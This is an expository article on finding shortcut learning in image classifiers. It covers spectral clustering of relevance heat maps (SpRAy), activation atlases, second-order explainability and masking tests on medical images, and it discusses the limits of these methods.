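For a list $v$ with one number per map, entry $i$ of $Lv$ is $\sum_j w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$. If a group of maps has no links to the rest, we can give its members the value 1 and all other maps 0. Linked maps then have equal values, so $Lv = 0$. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of completely separate groups.

Six maps that form two separate triangles have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the triangles changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The maps now form one connected group, but the small second eigenvalue and the jump after it, called an eigengap, still indicate two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable, and ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue to find candidates for inspection.

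They also plotted the maps with t-SNE at a perplexity of 7. They set the distances to $1/(w_{ij}+\varepsilon)$ with a small $\varepsilon$, which puts linked maps about 1 apart and all others very far apart. The groups in the plot matched the clusters, as expected when both methods use the same links.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue of all the classes. Its maps formed four clusters, which marked:

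- a horse and rider;
- a source tag in portrait photographs;
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping;
- a source tag in landscape photographs.

The tag was a line of copyright text at the bottom of about 20% of the horse photographs. It probably produced two clusters because fitting portrait and landscape photographs to the same grid put the text in different cells. The photographs themselves and the deep network's maps each formed a single main group, so the four clusters came from how the Fisher vector classifier worked rather than from obvious differences between the photographs.

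The Fisher vector classifier's accuracy gave little sign of a problem. Its average precision for horses was 80.45%, close to the deep network's 81.60%. In hindsight, the small gap is suspicious, because over all 20 classes the classifier averaged 59.99% and the deep network 72.12%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited individual photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it. The deep network detected similar shares in both, so the tagged photographs were probably not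 just easier to classify.

Comparing groups of photographs without editing them can mislead. Both classifiers did better on horses when the photograph included a hurdle, but the deep network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdle. The horses in these photographs mostly faced the camera, which may explain the better result.

An averaged map could also have raised suspicion about the tag. The Fisher vector classifier's mean map for horses was bright along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, because the tag was always in roughly the same place.

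### A shortcut that manual inspection missed

SpRAy's second discovery is better evidence that clustering is useful, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. The deep network accepts only square images, so they had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. In many aeroplane photographs, this produced plain blue strips. A small cluster of aeroplane heat maps was bright on these strips.

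The heat maps showed that the network was using the artificial border. The average relevance outside the aeroplanes was fairly low and did not reveal this. A group in the t-SNE plot was not suspicious on its own, because the photographs themselves also formed a cluster of aeroplanes against blue sky.

To confirm this, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the original padding with five alternatives: mirrored image content, cropping, a sky-blue strip, a strip of one random colour, and random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, noise the most and sky blue the least. Sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score for some photographs of other objects. Padding at the top and bottom had a larger effect than padding at the sides. The network could still recognise many aeroplanes by their shape, so the border was only one of its cues.

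### Later work with clustered maps

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended SpRAy to ImageNet and to datasets of faces and skin lesions. They note that the original procedure still needed a lot of manual work, especially for datasets with hundreds of classes.

They also developed two ways to remove a shortcut after finding it. Both start by modeling how the network represents the shortcut, for example as the direction a probe finds between representations of images with the shortcut and images without it. One method suppresses the signal along that direction and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The other adds the shortcut to training images of every class, so that it no longer predicts any class, and continues training.

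*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises clustering for providing no statistical test for a whole dataset. Its method divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the average rankings of three networks with permutation tests. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method but returns to clustering, because an average over the dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

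To use their method, the auditor has to name a sensitive attribute, such as sex. One additional network predicts this attribute, and another predicts the original label from training data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. For each image, Achara and colleagues take the block rankings of the audited network and the attribute network and remove what the balanced network's ranking can explain. If $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the standardised remainders for block $i$, and there are $R$ blocks, the correlation is

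$$\rho = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}.$$

A positive product for a block supports the suspicion of a shortcut. But the product is also positive when both remainders are negative, so a block can be bright on the map even though both networks rank it lower than expected.

Achara and colleagues cluster these maps together with similar maps for task-relevant evidence. Across five image collections, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, the clusters had different error rates, which gives an auditor a reason to inspect some clusters first. The method cannot find a shortcut connected with an attribute that nobody has named.

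### Second-order explainability

SpRAy compares maps by position, so it can miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in each image. Second-order explainability compares what the maps mark. Zeng, Gunraj and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Explainability*, average each channel of a convolutional layer over the grid, using the heat map as weights. With $m_{ij}$ for the heat map and $A^k_{ij}$ for channel $k$,

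$$f_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}.$$

Suppose a channel has the value 4 in the one cell that contains earmuffs and 0 elsewhere. If the heat map puts all its weight on that cell, $f_k$ is 4, wherever the cell is. If the map puts half its weight there and half on a chainsaw, $f_k$ is 2. An image in which the network uses both objects can therefore fall between two clusters.

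Zeng and colleagues reduce the resulting lists to 50 principal components and plot them with t-SNE. For the chainsaw class of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, two groups showed parts of the saw itself, the chain and the handle. Two smaller groups showed other objects, one earmuffs and the other logs and wooden sculptures. They interpret these smaller groups as learned biases, but don't report removing earmuffs or logs from any photographs to check.

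They did run a test on a second network, which outlines objects. In photographs of a hand drill, a kind of object absent from the training data, one group of maps highlighted a large logo. The outline was incomplete in 37% of predictions for drills with the logo side facing up, compared with 14% for the other side. Covering the logo raised the mean average precision, a measure of how well the predicted outlines match the true ones, from 0.592 to 0.618.

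This supports the suspicion that the logo interfered with the outline, although covering another part of the drill would have been a useful control. According to the abstract, removing irrelevant concepts from the training set can improve performance, but the drill experiment changed the test images without retraining the network.

### Activation atlases

Activation atlases start from the representations instead of heat maps. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and recorded a layer's channel values at one random position in each photograph. They placed each list of values as a point in the plane, usually with UMAP, and drew a grid over the layout. For each grid cell, they averaged the lists and generated an image that produces a similar response in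 the network. The result is a sheet of small pictures, with areas showing things such as fur, water, text and fruit.

They also estimated which class each cell supports. If $h$ is the list of channel values at one position and $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, the estimate is

$$h\cdot\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h}.$$

This resembles Grad-CAM but doesn't average the gradient over positions. Averaging the estimates within a cell shows which class the cell most supports.

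Carter and colleagues got better results with t-SNE for atlases of a single class. A comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a picture that resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

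They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the prediction changed to the intended class in about two out of five cases. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about half. They also compared the patches with random noise, since any patch hides part of the original object. The tests are useful because the generated pictures are ambiguous, so the network might not have responded to a real baseball.

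An atlas shares the weaknesses of mean maps and t-SNE plots, and it also depends on the size of the grid cells. Carter and colleagues tried clustering algorithms too, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

### Hiding the relevant part of medical images

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used masking to test for shortcuts without having to guess what they were. They hid either the part of a medical image that doctors need for the diagnosis or everything else. They used two datasets, one of 93,203 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions and one of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors check the optic disc for glaucoma.

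They trained convolutional networks on full images and on four masked versions. Two versions hid the lungs or the disc, one along the exact outline and one with a surrounding box. The other two hid everything outside the outline or the box.

Networks tested on the kind of image they were trained on detected effusion, or fluid around the lungs, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.85 and 0.93. The lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the box around the lungs hidden. A simple model using only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the images without lungs contained useful information beyond these three facts.

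Training a network on images without lungs can show only that information about the condition is present outside them. The results from the network trained on full images are evidence that it uses this information. For all five conditions, it did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs, cut out along their exact outline. On the lungs alone, it performed near or below chance for three conditions.

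Some of the information outside the lungs may be medically relevant. An enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and effusion can extend beyond their outline. But a radiology resident who examined a sample of images with the lungs hidden found only two of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks probably used something that the resident did not recognise as a sign of disease.

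Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on full X-rays from another collection. Those trained on images without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. The researchers partly expected this because shortcuts often don't transfer between hospitals. However, the lack of lungs in the training images could alone have lowered the scores.

The results for the eye photographs were different:

| What the image shows | Eye: AUC | Eye: similarity to full image | Chest: similarity to full image |
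|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 | – | – |
| Region hidden, exact outline | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Region hidden, box | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Only the region, exact outline | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Only the region, box | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The AUCs come from networks trained and tested on the same kind of image. The similarities are average cosine similarities between representations in the network trained on full images.

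Without the optic disc, the AUC was close to chance, as it should be. But a network can use the right region of an image and still rely on the wrong feature. Doctors look at the proportions of structures within the disc, not just its size. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area only in the glaucoma images, the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. This shows that the network responds strongly to the size of the visible area, which normally depends on the size of the disc.

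### Whether the pictures would have revealed the problem

The t-SNE plots would probably not have revealed it. For the chest X-rays, each masked version formed a separate group, and some of these groups slightly overlapped the full images. This shows that masking changes the representation, but it doesn't show which part of the image the diagnosis depends on. For the eyes, the full images and the images without the disc overlapped completely, even though the AUCs suggest that the network did not ignore the disc.

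Cosine similarity has the same problem. For the chest X-rays, an image without lungs was closer to the full image than lungs alone were (0.90 compared with 0.76), which agrees with the masking test. The difference was larger for the eyes (0.97 compared with 0.69), although there was much less evidence that the networks could do without the disc. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the similarity may simply reflect how many pixels two images share. The disc covers a small part of the photograph, so hiding it leaves most pixels unchanged.

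The heat maps were more useful for finding shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which hides different combinations of image patches and divides the resulting change in the output among the patches. Some maps for enlarged hearts highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease but do not enlarge the heart, so an auditor could recognise this shortcut and test it.

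In X-rays without lungs, the maps also marked areas near the edge that contained nothing obviously relevant, so an auditor would know that something was wrong but not what it was. In the eye images, the maps marked the disc, which looked reassuring, and the outer boundary, which differed between the three cameras. The maps could not show whether the network was using the disc's size or its internal proportions.

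Heat maps alone could therefore have led an auditor to the pacemakers, but not to the finding that the network did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. The researchers did not cluster the maps. Clustering might have shown how many images contained a pacemaker, but would not have explained the marked edges.

### Shortcuts that clustering can miss

A shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise pattern or a slight difference in brightness, leaves no distinct region on the map. For example, a shortcut might add a total relevance of 1 to a map of 400 cells. If it all falls in one cell, the map moves by a distance of 1. If it is spread evenly, each cell gains 0.0025 and the map moves by only $\sqrt{400\times 0.0025^2}=0.05$. The smaller shift can easily disappear among ordinary differences between images.

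A rare shortcut may form no visible cluster. With 300 images, SpRAy links each map to about six neighbours, so a separate cluster needs at least seven members. If only five images have the shortcut, each of their maps must link to at least one map outside the group. A larger sample helps because the minimum cluster size grows more slowly than the sample, reaching only about eight for 1,300 images. Because t-SNE tends to pull outliers in, the maps farthest from their nearest neighbours are also worth inspecting.

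Finally, the analyst has to recognise the shortcut. Anders and colleagues point out that whether a feature is a shortcut often depends on what the analyst expects and knows about the subject. Hurdles are a reasonable clue that a photograph contains a horse, but a poor basis for a system that has to find horses in fields. Natural shortcuts are also harder to find than planted backdoors because they usually appear alongside real evidence and have a weaker effect, whereas a backdoor trigger overrides all other evidence.

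### Recent tests with planted shortcuts

Several recent studies plant a shortcut and measure whether an explanation method detects it, but they test only parts of the procedure. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) covers classifiers that take both an image and a text. A marker planted in images of handwritten digits raised the image's average share of the explanation from 39.6% to 74.9%. Such shifts distinguished shortcut-driven predictions from others with an AUC of 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for a medical dataset.

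Even so, false alarms can be a problem when the shortcut is rare. At one threshold, the method detected 81.0% of text shortcuts, with a false-positive rate of 4.4% on the digits. If 50 of 1,000 inputs had the shortcut, the method would flag about 40 of those and about 42 of the other 950, so roughly half the flagged inputs would be false alarms.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies how common the shortcut is. In a task with dogs, ships and automobiles, a small patch served as a shortcut for "dog". The researchers then added the patch to images of ships. The more training images had contained the patch, the larger the share of the most important pixels that fell inside it. When few training images contain the patch, a map may miss it because the method is weak or because the network hardly uses the patch. Measuring how often the patch changes a prediction shows which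 explanation is right.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block, with one colour per class, in the training images at 11 rates from 0% to 100%, and trains a separate classifier at each rate. The average importance of a fixed list of real concepts correlated with the rate at 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. The positive correlation is puzzling, since one would expect a network that relies more on the block to rely less on real concepts. The average also doesn't identify the block, so an auditor would still have to find it.

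None of these three experiments involved clustering heat maps or having a person look for an unknown shortcut in the clusters. The 2022 planted-shortcut study included a user test, but it used maps of single images. To test the whole procedure, researchers would plant shortcuts at several rates, include some clean networks, and give the clusters to analysts who don't know which networks are which. The researchers could then report how many shortcuts the analysts found, how many false suspicions they raised, and how many of those they rejected after changing the images.
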